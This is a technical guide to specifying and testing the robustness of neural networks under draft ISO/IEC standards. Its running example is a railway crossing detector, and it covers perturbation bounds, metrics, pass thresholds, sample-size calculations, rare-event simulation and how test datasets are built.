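An OOD property should name the other domain. ISO/IEC allow the tester to choose Austrian German alone, Austrian and Swiss German, or every form of German spoken outside the intended domain, including those in Belgium, Luxembourg and Liechtenstein. A single error rate for a broad group can be misleading. If the recogniser gets 8% of words wrong in 900 Austrian recordings and 40% wrong in 100 Swiss ones of similar length, the overall error rate is 11.2%, far below what a user in Zurich is likely to experience.

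### Putting bounds on a perturbation

Engineers bound a perturbation by choosing a measure of change and a maximum. For images, two common measures count pixel changes in different ways:

L∞: the largest change to any pixel value is at most ε.

L0: the number of pixels that change is at most k.

An L∞ budget lets every pixel change a little, whereas an L0 budget allows any change to a few pixels. ISO/IEC ask in Part 2 whether a network's label changes if someone modifies an arbitrary pixel, which corresponds to an L0 budget of one pixel (k = 1). A colour image of 100 by 100 pixels has about 168 billion such variations, and a computer that classifies 10,000 images a second could test them all in a little over six months. An L∞ budget of just 2 levels out of 255 allows up to five options for each of the image's 30,000 values. The number of variations can then have almost 21,000 digits, so only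 a proof can cover them all.

Small L∞ budgets suit electronic noise with a known maximum, and L0 budgets suit dead pixels in a camera chip. Other changes, such as brightness, affect the whole image in a way that a single number can describe. To vary the brightness by up to 5%, an engineer multiplies all pixel values by the same factor between 0.95 and 1.05. No value then changes by more than 13 levels, so a proof for an L∞ budget of 13 also covers these brightness changes. A network that fails the L∞ test may still handle them well, because the L∞ budget also permits noise patterns that no change in lighting could produce.

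Rotation needs its own bound, because even a small rotation can change pixel values by far more than a small L∞ budget allows. Rotating an image by 5 degrees moves a point that is 50 pixels from the centre by about 4.4 pixels. This can put a white post where there was dark background, changing those pixel values by 200 levels or more. The property should also state how the software fills the corners left empty by the rotation, since a network may react to black triangles that a tilted camera would never produce.

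For sensors that record over time, the bounds can describe typical faults:

- a constant offset, such as a thermometer that reads up to 1 °C too high
- a drift of up to 0.1 °C a day
- a reading that sticks at one value for up to 10 seconds
- mains hum in a heart recording, written as x′(t) = x(t) + A sin(2π × 50t), with A up to 0.1 millivolts and t in seconds

### Whether the bounds represent real conditions

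ISO/IEC call mathematical bounds of this kind proxy specifications, because they stand in for conditions such as weather. Some represent those conditions poorly. In a common model of fog, the light from an object fades exponentially with distance and the brightness of the fog replaces it. If visibility, the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, is 50 metres, about 30% of the light from a person 20 metres away reaches the camera. A dark coat with a pixel value of 40, seen through fog with a value of 200, then appears as 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 200 = 152, a change of 112 levels. A proof for an L∞ budget of 8 levels would be almost no evidence of how the network behaves in such fog, even if a supplier presented it as evidence of robustness to bad weather.

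In *Industrial AI Robustness Card*, Windmann, Lyashenko and colleagues (2025) argue that adversarial changes rarely occur in practice and that formal stability guarantees often do not show which real perturbations a network can tolerate. For industrial time series, they prefer to test sensor faults and other realistic scenarios, raising the severity in steps and plotting the performance at each one. Their only case study uses a simulated penicillin fermentation, which illustrates the method but does not show that the approach predicts failures better than formal guarantees do.

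Their objection is strong for a sealed sensor in a factory but weaker where someone may tamper with the input, since an attacker looks for the rare pattern that realistic tests leave out. Engineers can also reduce the gap by setting bounds on the physical cause. In the fog model, they could test or prove the property for visibility of 50 metres and above. They would then need to check the model against photographs of real fog, in which headlights glare and the density varies from place to place.

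### Matching properties to tasks

A time series is a type of data rather than a task, but it has its own row in the table below because its perturbations differ from those of images. The limits in the table are invented.

| Task | Main property | Example | Typical bounds | What else to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Stability | "Occupied" stays "occupied" when brightness changes by up to 5% | Brightness, rotation, pixel budgets | Relevance, if a person could do the task |
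| Regression | Sensitivity | The estimated distance to an obstacle changes by at most 0.5 metres | Sensor noise, range of each input | Error against the true value |
| Closed-loop control | Reachability | The robot touches no wall within 60 seconds | Starting positions, sensor error, floor grip | Whether the model of the surroundings is accurate |
| Time series | Sensitivity for a forecast, stability for an alarm | The forecast changes by at most 2 °C if one sensor reads 1 °C too high | Offset, drift, gaps, hum | Relevance of each sensor to the alarm |

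Many products need more than one property. For example, a car that classifies obstacles, estimates their distance and then brakes needs a property for each function and a reachability property for the car as a whole.

### Common errors

Some goals are too vague to test. "The network shall be stable under realistic lighting" would allow one tester to dim a few noon photographs by 5% and another to point the camera at a setting sun. A testable version might be "For each daytime test image that the network correctly labels 'occupied', the label stays the same when all pixel values are multiplied by any single factor between 0.7 and 1.3." A setting sun would need a separate property, because glare does not brighten every pixel equally.

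Another error is to choose a property because a tool supports it. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) states that most verification research takes local robustness as its specification. A team that starts from the available software will therefore probably choose robustness to L∞-bounded changes in sample images. The tool can also determine which part of the system the property covers. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025) describes a space application in which a processing step turns the data into histograms and small networks then classify them. The proofs cover only the networks, so they do not address the possibility that a small fault in the original data could cause a large change in a histogram. An assessor can ask which entry in the scope each property came from, and which entries have no property.

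Networks can also be stable but wrong. A network that labels every image "clear" is perfectly stable, but it would not stop a train from hitting a person on the track. Such a network can pass under some definitions of stability. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) requires only that the output match the network's output for the original image, even if that output was wrong. *Scaling Neural Network Verification* starts from a correctly labelled sample, which excludes original images the network got wrong but doesn't show how many there were. Stability figures, like all claims of robustness, therefore need to be reported with a performance figure.

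A system can also be robust but unstable, as ISO notes. Suppose testers photograph 1,000 occupied crossings in clear weather and again in fog, and the network misses 20 in clear weather and a different 20 in fog. Its miss rate is 2% in both conditions, but the labels it gives to 40 of the crossings change.

*RBT4DNN* (2025) similarly argues that robustness alone cannot define a correct component, and adds requirements that link an input's content to the output. For the crossing, one requirement could be that any image with a person on the track gets the label "occupied". Testers could check this with minimal pairs, which are inputs that differ only in the condition being tested. One pair could show the same view of the track, first empty and then with a child on it, and the network would pass only if its output changed.

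## Setting thresholds and working out how much testing they need

A stability property may hold for some images and fail for others, so testing thousands of images produces thousands of results. Engineers summarize these with a metric, such as the share of images that fail, and compare it with a threshold. This comparison is unreliable unless they test enough images.

### Matching the metric to the costly error

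The classification metrics that ISO lists in Part 1 include recall, the share of real positives that a network finds, and precision, the share of its positive labels that are right. Suppose the crossing network handles 100,000 requests, and the crossing is occupied at 200 of them. The network misses 2% of the occupied crossings and labels 5% of the clear ones "occupied". Its recall is 196/200, or 98%. It raises 4,990 false alarms, so its precision is 196/5,186, or less than 4%. Missing an occupied crossing is the fatal error, and recall measures how well the network avoids it. A signaller can use precision to judge how far to trust an alarm.

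Accuracy, the share of labels that are right, would be a poor metric here. The network scores 95%, but a network that always outputs "clear" would score 99.8%. Balanced accuracy, which averages the recall of each class, is 96.5% for the first network and 50% for the second.

Precision also depends on the proportion of test images that show an occupied crossing. On a set with equal numbers of occupied and unoccupied crossings, the same network would have a precision of 95%. If a smaller proportion of the fog images than of the clear-weather images show occupied crossings, precision will be lower in fog even if fog has no effect on the network.

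Most classifiers produce a score and apply a cut-off to it. Lowering the cut-off for "occupied" raises recall and causes more false alarms. Testers should therefore fix the cut-off before the test and keep it the same in both conditions, unless the product itself changes it in fog.

For networks that output a number, the usual metrics are the root mean square error (RMSE) and the maximum error. To find the RMSE, testers square the errors, average them and take the square root. If 99 distance estimates are wrong by 0.1 metres and one is wrong by 10 metres, the RMSE is about 1 metre, the same as if every estimate were wrong by 1 metre. RMSE suits a forecast whose errors average out over time, but the maximum error matters more for a car that must brake before an obstacle.

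The largest error found in testing may not be the largest possible, because further tests could find a larger one. One solution is to prove an upper limit on the error with formal methods. Another is to replace the maximum error with a failure rate, by counting how often the error exceeds a threshold such as 2 metres. *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (Levene and Harris, 2026) proposes a measure that suggests, with high probability, an upper bound on the mean squared error under a given amount of input noise. The measure needs no access to the network's internals, but a network can still make rare large errors when its mean squared error is bounded.

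### Three kinds of threshold

The draft of Part 3 contains three kinds of pass threshold. The figures for the crossing are invented.

| Threshold | What testers compare with it | Example for the crossing | Where it is most useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest performance drop | The score in normal conditions minus the score in perturbed conditions | Recall falls by at most 2 points in fog | Out-of-distribution conditions |
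| Largest failure rate | The share of individual tests that fail | At most 0.1% of images change label when they become 20% darker | Perturbations that engineers can model and apply directly |
| Critical probability | The estimated probability that a random perturbation violates the property | Random pixel noise changes the label of a given image with a probability below 10⁻⁹ | Rare failures that testers look for by simulation |

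A critical probability is meaningful only if engineers specify how the perturbations are distributed. They might assume, for example, that each pixel changes by up to 8 levels and that all such changes are equally likely. The same network would have a different violation probability under a different assumption.

### Justifying the threshold before the test

For all three kinds, the organisation must set the threshold before the assessment, and ISO/IEC require it to base its choice on the task, the domain, the use case and existing knowledge. An organisation that cannot choose a value at the start of the project may wait until it has measured baseline performance during development, but it must choose before it has the robustness results.

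The best way to justify a threshold is to start from the harm a failure could cause. In *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) argue that the reliability required of a network should follow from the requirement on the whole system, including any backup. They measure reliability as the probability of failure per demand, where a demand is an occasion when the network has to act.

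By the earlier figures, about 73 requests a year come when the crossing is occupied. If the railway tolerates one wrong release in 100 years, a network that acts alone may miss at most 0.01/73 of these cases, or about 0.00014. If a radar must also report the track clear, and it misses 1 occupied crossing in 100, the network may miss 0.014 of them, a hundred times as many, provided the two fail independently. Zhao and colleagues warn that dividing a requirement between two channels in this way is an unsolved problem, because a difficult case is likely to make both fail.

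### Sample sizes when no failure is allowed

Suppose the largest acceptable failure rate is p, and the testers decide to accept no failures at all. If the true rate were p, a run of n independent samples would contain no failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The testers choose n to make this probability at most 5%:

n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p), rounded up.

Testers need 2,995 samples for p = 0.001 and 299,572 for p = 0.00001. Dividing 3 by p is a quick way to get almost the same answers.

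If all 2,995 samples pass, the testers can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.001. A network with a failure rate of 0.001 or more would pass such a test at most one time in twenty. This does not mean that the tested network has a 95% chance of having a failure rate below 0.001. For 99% confidence, 4,603 samples must all pass.

The formula assumes independent samples that represent the conditions of use. Three thousand consecutive video frames of one pedestrian are closer to one sample than to three thousand, because a network that misses the person in one frame will probably miss the same person in the next.

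### When some samples fail

Suppose the threshold is a failure rate of 0.001 and 5 of 10,000 samples fail. The measured rate is 0.0005, half the threshold. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which five or fewer failures would have a 5% probability. That rate is about 0.00105, which is above the threshold, so the network fails. With four failures, the bound would be about 0.00092 and the network would pass.

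A test plan that allows no failures needs the fewest samples, but it rejects many good networks. A network with a true failure rate of 0.0001, a tenth of the allowed rate, still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 2,995 samples. If testers repeat the test for each of twenty perturbations, the network has about a 1 in 400 chance of passing them all. Allowing up to five failures in about 10,500 samples takes three and a half times as many samples, but it gives the same protection against bad networks, and the good network would pass all twenty tests about 98% of the time.

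The protocol should state the number of allowed failures as well as the threshold. Zero failures in 2,995 samples and one failure in about 4,740 both give 95% confidence if the team chose the plan in advance. If the team instead starts with 2,995 samples and would add about 1,750 more after seeing one failure, a network exactly at the threshold has a 7.6% chance of passing overall, and each further extension would raise that chance.

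### Sample sizes for a performance drop

A performance drop is the difference between two uncertain measurements. Suppose a network scores 98.0% on 2,000 images in normal conditions and 96.5% on a separate 2,000 in perturbed conditions. The drop is 1.5 points, and its standard error is

√(0.98 × 0.02/2,000 + 0.965 × 0.035/2,000) ≈ 0.0052, or 0.52 points.

Only the upper limit matters here, so testers add 1.645 standard errors to the estimate, which gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of about 2.35 points. If the threshold is 2 points, the test has not shown that the network meets it.

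With about 5,800 images in each set, the same two scores would give an upper bound of 2 points. That is too few images, because if a network's true drop is 1.5 points, its measured drop will exceed 1.5 about half the time. To give such a network a 90% chance of passing, the testers need about 18,300 images in each set.

Minimal pairs can reduce the number of scenes needed. Suppose the testers use the same 2,000 scenes in both conditions, and the network gets 32 scenes right only in normal conditions and 2 right only in perturbed ones. The drop is again 1.5 points, but its standard error is now about 0.29 points because the scenes that are hard in both conditions cancel out. The upper bound on the drop is 1.98 points, so the network passes.

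### Measured values and upper bounds

Under the December 2025 draft of Part 3, both the 5 failures in 10,000 and the drop of 1.5 points would count as passes, because a system "shall be considered robust" if the measured value is below the threshold. The draft does not require a margin of uncertainty, whereas Part 1 describes the decision as the outcome of an appropriate statistical test.

Under the draft's rule, a supplier could improve a network's odds of passing by testing it on fewer samples. If a network's true failure rate is 0.002, twice a threshold of 0.001, it has an 82% chance of showing no failures in a test of 100 samples. Its measured rate would then be zero, which is below the threshold. In a test of 500 samples, the chance of showing no failures is lower but still 37%.

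An organisation can avoid this by requiring the upper bound, rather than the measured value, to be below the threshold. A network that meets this criterion also meets the draft's, because the measured value is always below the bound. An assessor who receives only a percentage should ask for the number of samples and failures and calculate the bound from them.

### Counting evidence from development

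The calculations so far ignore what the team knew before the test. Zhao and colleagues propose using conservative Bayesian inference to include this knowledge. The assessor states only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.0001. This belief is based on evidence from development, such as proofs of local robustness. The calculation then assumes the least favourable distribution of failure rates that fits the belief.

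With that belief and a threshold of 0.001, the least favourable case is a 90% probability that the failure rate is 0.0001 and a 10% probability that it is just above 0.001. About 830 failure-free samples then raise the confidence that the network meets the threshold to 95%. If the initial confidence is 50%, the assessor needs about 3,270 samples, more than the ordinary formula requires.

Most of the reduction in testing therefore comes from the initial 90% belief, which is the hardest part to justify. A proof of robustness to pixel noise around some sample images gives little reason to believe any particular failure rate in service. The method also assumes that neither the network nor its surroundings change. Its main advantage is that the assessor must write down the initial belief, so others can challenge it.

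### Why very low failure rates defeat plain sampling

Showing that a failure rate is below a limit p takes about 3/p samples. Measuring a rate of p with a standard error of 10% takes more, about 100/p, because the standard error from n samples is roughly 1/√(np) of the rate. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) states the same rule as 10ʳ⁺² samples for a probability of 10⁻ʳ.

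| Failure rate | Failure-free samples to show that the rate is lower, with 95% confidence | Samples to measure the rate with a 10% error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 299 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 100,000 |
| 0.00001 | 299,572 | 10 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | about 3 billion | 100 billion |

A computer that classifies 10,000 images a second could process 3 billion in three and a half days. But at 73 occupied requests a year, one crossing would take about 41 million years to supply that many photographs.

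Rare-event simulation reduces the number of times the network has to run, but a computer must be able to generate the inputs. It therefore suits tests with noise, brightness changes or simulated traffic, but it cannot make up for missing photographs of real fog.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting breaks one rare event into a chain of fairly common ones. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) adapted it to neural networks. Each perturbed input gets a score for how close the network is to an error. For a classifier, this is the network's highest output for any wrong label minus its output for the original label. A difference of zero or more is a violation.

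The simulation starts with, for example, 10,000 random perturbations of an image. It keeps the 1,000 with the highest scores and takes the lowest of these as the first level. It then copies the survivors until there are 10,000 again and alters each copy at random many times, rejecting any change that takes the score back below the level. The new set again has a best tenth, which gives a second level closer to a violation, and the process repeats until the level reaches zero. The violation probability is the product of the shares that survived:

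P(violation) = P₁ × P₂ × … × P_K.

If each of five levels keeps a tenth of the samples and 30% of the last set are violations, the estimated probability of a violation is 0.1⁵ × 0.3, or 3 in a million.

Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already shown that 172 of 500 properties of this network could be violated and the other 328 could not. Plain sampling with 10 billion samples per property missed 8 of the 172, while splitting found violations of all of them. Neither method found violations of the other 328. A typical run of splitting took about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for plain sampling. On an image classifier with about two million weights, the two methods agreed wherever failures were common enough for plain sampling to measure.

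The number of runs saved depends on how rare the failure is. In the collision test, the simulation altered 10,000 samples 1,000 times at each level, which is 10 million runs of the network. Estimating a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ takes about ten levels, or roughly 100 million runs, whereas plain sampling would need a trillion for a 10% error. For a probability of 0.001, plain sampling needs fewer runs.

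If splitting finds a violation, the input is a real counterexample that anyone can check. The result is weaker if it finds none, because the simulation has to stop at some point, so Webb and colleagues set a minimum probability and treat anything lower as zero. They advise against relying on the method where an attacker chooses the input, because an attacker needs only one violation.

### Testing against a critical probability

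*Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) turns splitting into a pass-or-fail test. The simulation needs as few as two samples. At each step, it discards the sample with the lower score and replaces it with an altered copy of the other, whose score must stay above that of the discarded sample. The network fails if a violation appears within a fixed number of steps and passes otherwise.

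The number of steps depends on the critical probability. With two samples, each step lowers the natural logarithm of the remaining probability by 0.5 on average. Reaching 10⁻³⁰ means lowering it by about 69, which takes about 138 steps on average. Tit and colleagues use 167, so that a network whose violation probability is above 10⁻³⁰ has at most a 1% chance of passing. For 10⁻¹⁰, they need 64. For a critical probability p, the number of network runs grows with log(1/p), whereas in plain sampling it grows with 1/p. At 40 alterations per step, 167 steps take fewer than 7,000 runs.

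These guarantees assume that each replacement is independent of the sample it came from, which is only approximately true after 40 alterations. A test on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, suggests that the approximation matters. The researchers compared their method with a formal verifier on 225 combinations of network and property, using a critical probability of 10⁻⁵⁰. Their method passed all 107 cases that the verifier had proved, but it also passed 9 in which the property was false.

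Tit and colleagues attribute the nine errors to a critical probability that was still too high. This is hard to believe because the ACAS Xu networks have five inputs, so a cube-shaped region with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ would span only a ten-billionth of each input's range. It seems more likely that the samples never reached the violations. All ten repeat runs gave the same decisions, so repeating the test would not have exposed the problem.

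The method scales to large networks. On ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, it needed about 1,500 runs per image at a critical probability of 10⁻¹⁵. With the smallest noise range tested, 81 of 100 correctly classified images passed.

That figure of 10⁻¹⁵ applies to random noise on one particular image. It is not a failure rate in service, since 19 of the 100 images did not pass, but a supplier could easily misuse it as one. To show that fewer than 1 image in 1,000 would fail such a test, the assessor still needs 2,995 independent images without a failure.

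### Later rare-event methods

Several later methods try to guide the search better. *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (2023) uses gradients, which measure how the output changes as each input changes, while the earlier methods use only the outputs.

A common difficulty is that failures can lie in separate regions. Noise might hide a pedestrian by obscuring either the head or the legs, and all the surviving samples may end up near one of these two regions. *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (Kanjilal and Bect, 2026) describes how this makes estimates inaccurate in subset simulation, a close relative of multilevel splitting, and presents a version that keeps samples in several directions at each level.

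*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) replaces the hand-designed score with one learned from examples of failures and normal results. On 100 images of handwritten digits, plain sampling gave an average failure probability of 0.0040. Standard subset simulation gave 0.0096, 2.4 times as high, while estimates using the learned scores were within about 0.3% of the plain-sampling average. But a failure probability of 1 in 250 is not rare, so the experiment is weak evidence that the method works for probabilities such as 10⁻⁹. The paper's mathematical guarantee also limits only how far the estimate can exceed the true probability, not how far it can fall below it, which is the dangerous error for safety.

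In importance sampling, testers instead oversample a dangerous region and give those samples less weight to compensate. If they sample the region at 100 times its normal rate, each failure there counts as a hundredth of a failure. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) mixes these samples with ordinary ones, which keeps the weights within limits and allows a high-confidence bound on the failure probability.

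Some researchers avoid sampling error. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the input space into boxes and uses a formal verifier to find those that are entirely safe or entirely unsafe. If the safe boxes have a total probability of 0.9990 and the unsafe ones 0.0002, the violation probability must lie between 0.0002 and 0.0010. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) splits the problem according to whether individual neurons are active, which works better for networks with many inputs. Both results still depend on the assumed noise distribution.

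In *From Research to Practice* (2026), industry testers of automated driving systems said they already use techniques like subset simulation. They named the large number of variables in a traffic scenario as a key limitation.

### Scores for comparison only

The draft also describes two kinds of score that have no pass threshold. ISO/IEC recommend using them to compare networks rather than to assess one network in absolute terms.

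Separability scores estimate the smallest perturbation that could change a label. One way is to divide the network's margin by the steepest slope of its output. For the two-input neuron, this correctly gave 0.1/1.3, or about 0.077. In a large network, nobody knows the steepest slope, so the method samples slopes and extrapolates from the largest. An estimate of 0.8 instead of 1.3 would make changes of up to 0.125 appear safe, although a change of 0.08 could alter the label. Webb and colleagues note that a well-known score of this type is often larger than a perturbation already known to fool the network.

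Curvature scores measure how strongly the network bends the surface on which its outputs lie. The theory is that a network is more robust if this surface is simpler, which assumes that real data occupy a simple surface within the space of all possible inputs. Even where this is true, a given curvature doesn't correspond to any particular number of missed pedestrians, so an engineer has no basis for setting a threshold. A developer can still use the scores to choose which of several designs to test first.

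## Preparing the test data

The sample-size formulas assume independent, representative data. The data also partly define what a statistical test measures. A proof of robustness to fog needs a formula for fog, but a statistical test needs only foggy images and measures robustness to whatever they contain. ISO/IEC's draft of Part 3 therefore requires the organisation to document and justify how it designed each dataset and obtained the data, including any software that selected, generated or altered them.

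### Three types of dataset

| Type | Contents | Test it mainly serves | Example for the crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common dataset | Inputs like those expected in use | Tests that apply an automated change to each input | 5,000 ordinary images, which software then darkens by 20% |
| Instance-level contrastive data | Minimal pairs, each with one normal and one abnormal input | Failure rate | The same scene through a clean lens and a dirty one |
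| Set-level contrastive data | Two separate sets, one normal and one abnormal | Performance drop | 1,000 images in clear weather and 1,000 in fog |

Testers can compare the network's outputs on the same dataset before and after a change. This kind of stability test needs no labels, so it can use far more images than people could label.

Set-level data are often the easiest to collect, because the two sets can come from different sources and differ in size. But the condition under test must be the main difference between them. Suppose that in clear weather the network misses 2% of occupied crossings by day and 4% at dusk, and that fog adds 1 percentage point to both. If 10% of the clear images and 80% of the fog images were taken at dusk, the miss rates are 2.2% in clear weather and 4.6% in fog. Most of that 2.4-point rise is due to poor light. If instead 80% of the clear images and 10% of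 the fog images were taken at dusk, fog appears to lower the miss rate. Testers can avoid this problem by matching the two sets for time of day.

### Selecting and generating data

The draft lists four ways to acquire data: selecting existing inputs, generating new ones, finding minimal pairs and transforming existing data.

Selected recordings are real and include glare and odd clothing that nobody would think to simulate, but they contain few examples of rare conditions. With fog 2% of the time, only one or two of the crossing's 73 occupied requests a year would occur in fog, so even 100 such crossings would take nearly seven years to supply 1,000 foggy images. Selection can also make the test too easy, because an engineer who looks through foggy recordings and keeps those that show a person will leave out the people who are hardest to see in the fog.

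Test data can be generated manually or automatically. To generate it manually, the railway could close a crossing on foggy mornings and have staff walk across it. If they all wear orange vests, however, the network could pass the test by detecting the vests rather than the people. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (2019) gives a similar example, a set of animal photographs in which the background is wrongly correlated with the type of animal.

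Simulators and generative models can produce scenes too dangerous to stage, such as a child lying on the track. The draft permits such data but specifies no test for whether they resemble real data. ISO (2024) defines "fidelity" in Part 2 of its data-quality series, ISO/IEC 5259, as the degree to which a simulation reproduces a real object or condition in a measurable or perceivable way. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025) listed a separate ISO/IEC overview of synthetic data as still under development.

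A synthetic image that looks real to a person may still not be realistic enough, because networks can react to textures and noise that people overlook. A better check is to compare the network's results on real and synthetic images of the same conditions. If the network misses the target in 10 of 200 images in each set, both miss rates are 5%, but the 95% interval for the difference extends about 4 points either way. The miss rate on real images could therefore be well above the rate on synthetic ones. The check also requires real images, and synthetic data are most useful where there are none.

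An assessor can ask how the supplier tested the generator. *OpenLongTail* (2026), which presents a generator of rare driving scenes, tests it separately on new moments from training scenes and on entirely new scenes. The test on new scenes is more informative because a generator may reproduce familiar streets well but unfamiliar ones badly. The assessor should also ask whether the same generator produced the network's training images, because the network may have learned to rely on quirks in those images.

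### Finding and making minimal pairs

A fixed camera makes it easy to find minimal pairs of an empty crossing in clear weather and in fog. Pairs with people are much rarer, because the same person seldom stands in the same place on both days. Moving cameras add further differences. The paper on *nn-dependability-kit*, a set of software tools for safety engineering, shows six photographs of one place on a German motorway (Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg, 2018). The photographs vary in weather, light, lane and whether the road is wet, so two of them form a minimal pair only if they differ in only one of these. Some conditions, such as rain and a wet road, can hardly be separated.

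Testers can easily produce any number of pairs of original and altered images by transforming existing ones. Cheng and colleagues altered German traffic signs in seven ways, including artificial fog, snow and random noise. Noise reduced the network's confidence in one correct label from 100% to 16.6%. Over the whole dataset, artificial haze and fog had almost no effect, while snow reduced confidence much more. The fog result applies only to artificial fog, and real fog may affect the network differently.

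A transformed image also keeps the original's label, which may no longer be correct. The mirror image of a "keep left" sign is a "keep right" sign. If the danger zone at the crossing is a fixed area of the picture, shifting the image by 20 pixels can move a waiting pedestrian into that zone.

Artificial fog can make a person almost invisible even though the image's label is still correct. In the earlier fog model, with visibility of 50 metres, a dark coat 60 metres away differs from the fog by only about 4 levels out of 255. The team should decide before the test whether missing such a person counts as a failure or whether the network ought to hand over to the signaller.

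To find labels that a transformation has made wrong, someone can label a random sample of the transformed images without seeing the originals. If the sample has 299 images and every new label matches the inherited one, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the inherited labels are wrong.

### What ISO/IEC 5259 adds

The draft refers to ISO/IEC 5259 for guidance on data. Part 1 of this series covers terminology, Part 2 quality measures, Part 3 management requirements, Part 4 processes such as labelling, and Part 5 governance. ISO/IEC published Part 2 in November 2024, and ISO (2025) records its adoption as a European standard in May 2025. In Part 2, a data quality requirement combines a property of the data with an acceptance criterion, which can be a number or a judgement. The target population is the population the project team wants to draw conclusions about. For the crossing,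 it would be every request at the sites where the network will operate.

A reported data quality score can depend on human judgement. In *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics*, Jung, Restat and colleagues (2026) sorted the measures in Part 2 and an older standard by what a computer needs to calculate them. A computer can calculate label completeness, the share of images that have a label, from the data alone. It can calculate how independent the samples are once someone has chosen a method. The representativeness ratio needs an expert's judgement, and Jung and colleagues conclude that it cannot be automated. They also point out that the EU's AI Act requires test data for high-risk systems to be sufficiently representative, so this judgement can have legal consequences.

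### Completeness and representativeness

Aviation regulators ask for datasets that are both complete and representative. A complete dataset contains all the relevant conditions, and a representative one contains them in the proportions expected in use.

Data can cover most of a variable's range without matching its target distribution. In *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) examined 1.97 million rows of simulated encounters for networks that help aircraft avoid each other. When they divided the permitted height differences between the aircraft into 100 bins, about 90% of the bins contained data. But most of the data lay within 500 feet of zero, while the target distribution was spread over 2,800 feet in each direction. For the aircraft's own rate of climb or descent, more than a third of the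 bins were empty.

They measured the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ Pᵢ ln(Pᵢ/Qᵢ),

where Pᵢ is the target share of bin i and Qᵢ is its share of the data. A perfect match gives zero. Stefani and colleagues suggest treating 0.5 or more as a failure, and the height data scored 1.04. The target itself was an expert assumption rather than a record of real flights, so part of the mismatch could lie in the target.

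They rejected the more familiar chi-squared test because it becomes too strict on large datasets. With 1.97 million independent rows, it would reject a share of 50.2% where the target is 50%. Their second measure was Cramér's V, which corrects for the number of rows. The height data scored 0.17, which was rated "good". That score is hard to reconcile with their formula, which gives about 1 if half the target lies outside a band that holds nearly all the data. An assessor given such scores should also ask to see the histogram.

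Sometimes a team has good reason to depart from the proportions found in operation. Suppose requests at the crossing come in clear weather 70% of the time, rain 20%, fog 8% and snow 2%. A test set with equal numbers of images for each condition has a divergence of 0.53 and fails on this scale. But a representative set of 1,000 images would contain only 20 with snow, too few to estimate the miss rate in snow reliably. The team can use equal numbers and weight the results afterwards. If the miss rates are 2%, 3%, 5% and 10%, the plain average is 5%, while the average weighted by how often each condition occurs is 2.6%.

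### Covering combinations of conditions

Conditions also occur together. Suppose the supplier wants to sell the network for many crossings and describes the domain by four weather types, three light levels, three road types and five distances between the person and the camera. These make 4 × 3 × 3 × 5 = 180 combinations. Testing each with 100 images would require 18,000 images, and 100 images without a miss would show only that the miss rate in that combination is below about 3%.

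Pairwise coverage needs far fewer cases because it only requires every pair of values from two different attributes to appear together at least once. Weather and distance alone have 4 × 5 = 20 pairs, and each case contains only one of them, so the team needs at least 20 cases. The arrangement below shows that 20 are enough.

| | 5 m | 10 m | 20 m | 30 m | 40 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | day, footpath | dusk, lane | night, main road | day, footpath | dusk, lane |
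| Rain | dusk, main road | night, footpath | day, lane | dusk, main road | night, footpath |
| Fog | night, lane | day, main road | dusk, footpath | night, lane | day, main road |
| Snow | day, footpath | dusk, lane | night, main road | day, footpath | dusk, lane |

The 20 cases in the table take 2,000 images at 100 images per case. They include 20 of the 60 combinations of weather, light and distance. The only case with fog at 40 metres is by day, so a network that misses distant people on foggy nights could pass every test. Covering every combination of three values takes at least 60 cases.

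Pairwise coverage relies on the assumption that most failures depend on one or two conditions. This is doubtful for cameras. Fog and darkness both reduce contrast, and a distant object covers fewer pixels, so the three together can cause the network to miss an object even when each is moderate. Pairwise coverage also does not test differences within a category, such as between visibility of 50 and 400 metres, or conditions missing from the list. One image per case is also too few to give a useful failure rate.

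Measuring which pairs of attribute values the images cover helps a team plan what to collect next. In an example by Cheng and colleagues, five attributes make 72 combinations of values and 57 pairs. Their six motorway photographs cover only 6 combinations but 32 pairs, and the software proposes a next image that would add 7 more pairs. Engineers can exclude impossible cases, such as sunshine at night.

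The ISO/IEC draft requires tests of "meaningful combinations of perturbations" but gives no rule for choosing them. A reasonable plan is to cover all pairs, then add every larger combination that the hazard analysis identifies as dangerous. Testers should also report results for each combination separately, because a network that fails on every image in one of the 180 combinations would still score 99.4% on the full 18,000 images if it made no other errors.

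### Wrong labels

A wrong label can make the network look worse or better than it is. If 5 of 1,000 images labelled "occupied" actually show an empty crossing, a perfect network appears to miss 0.5% of occupied crossings, which is five times a failure threshold of 0.1%.

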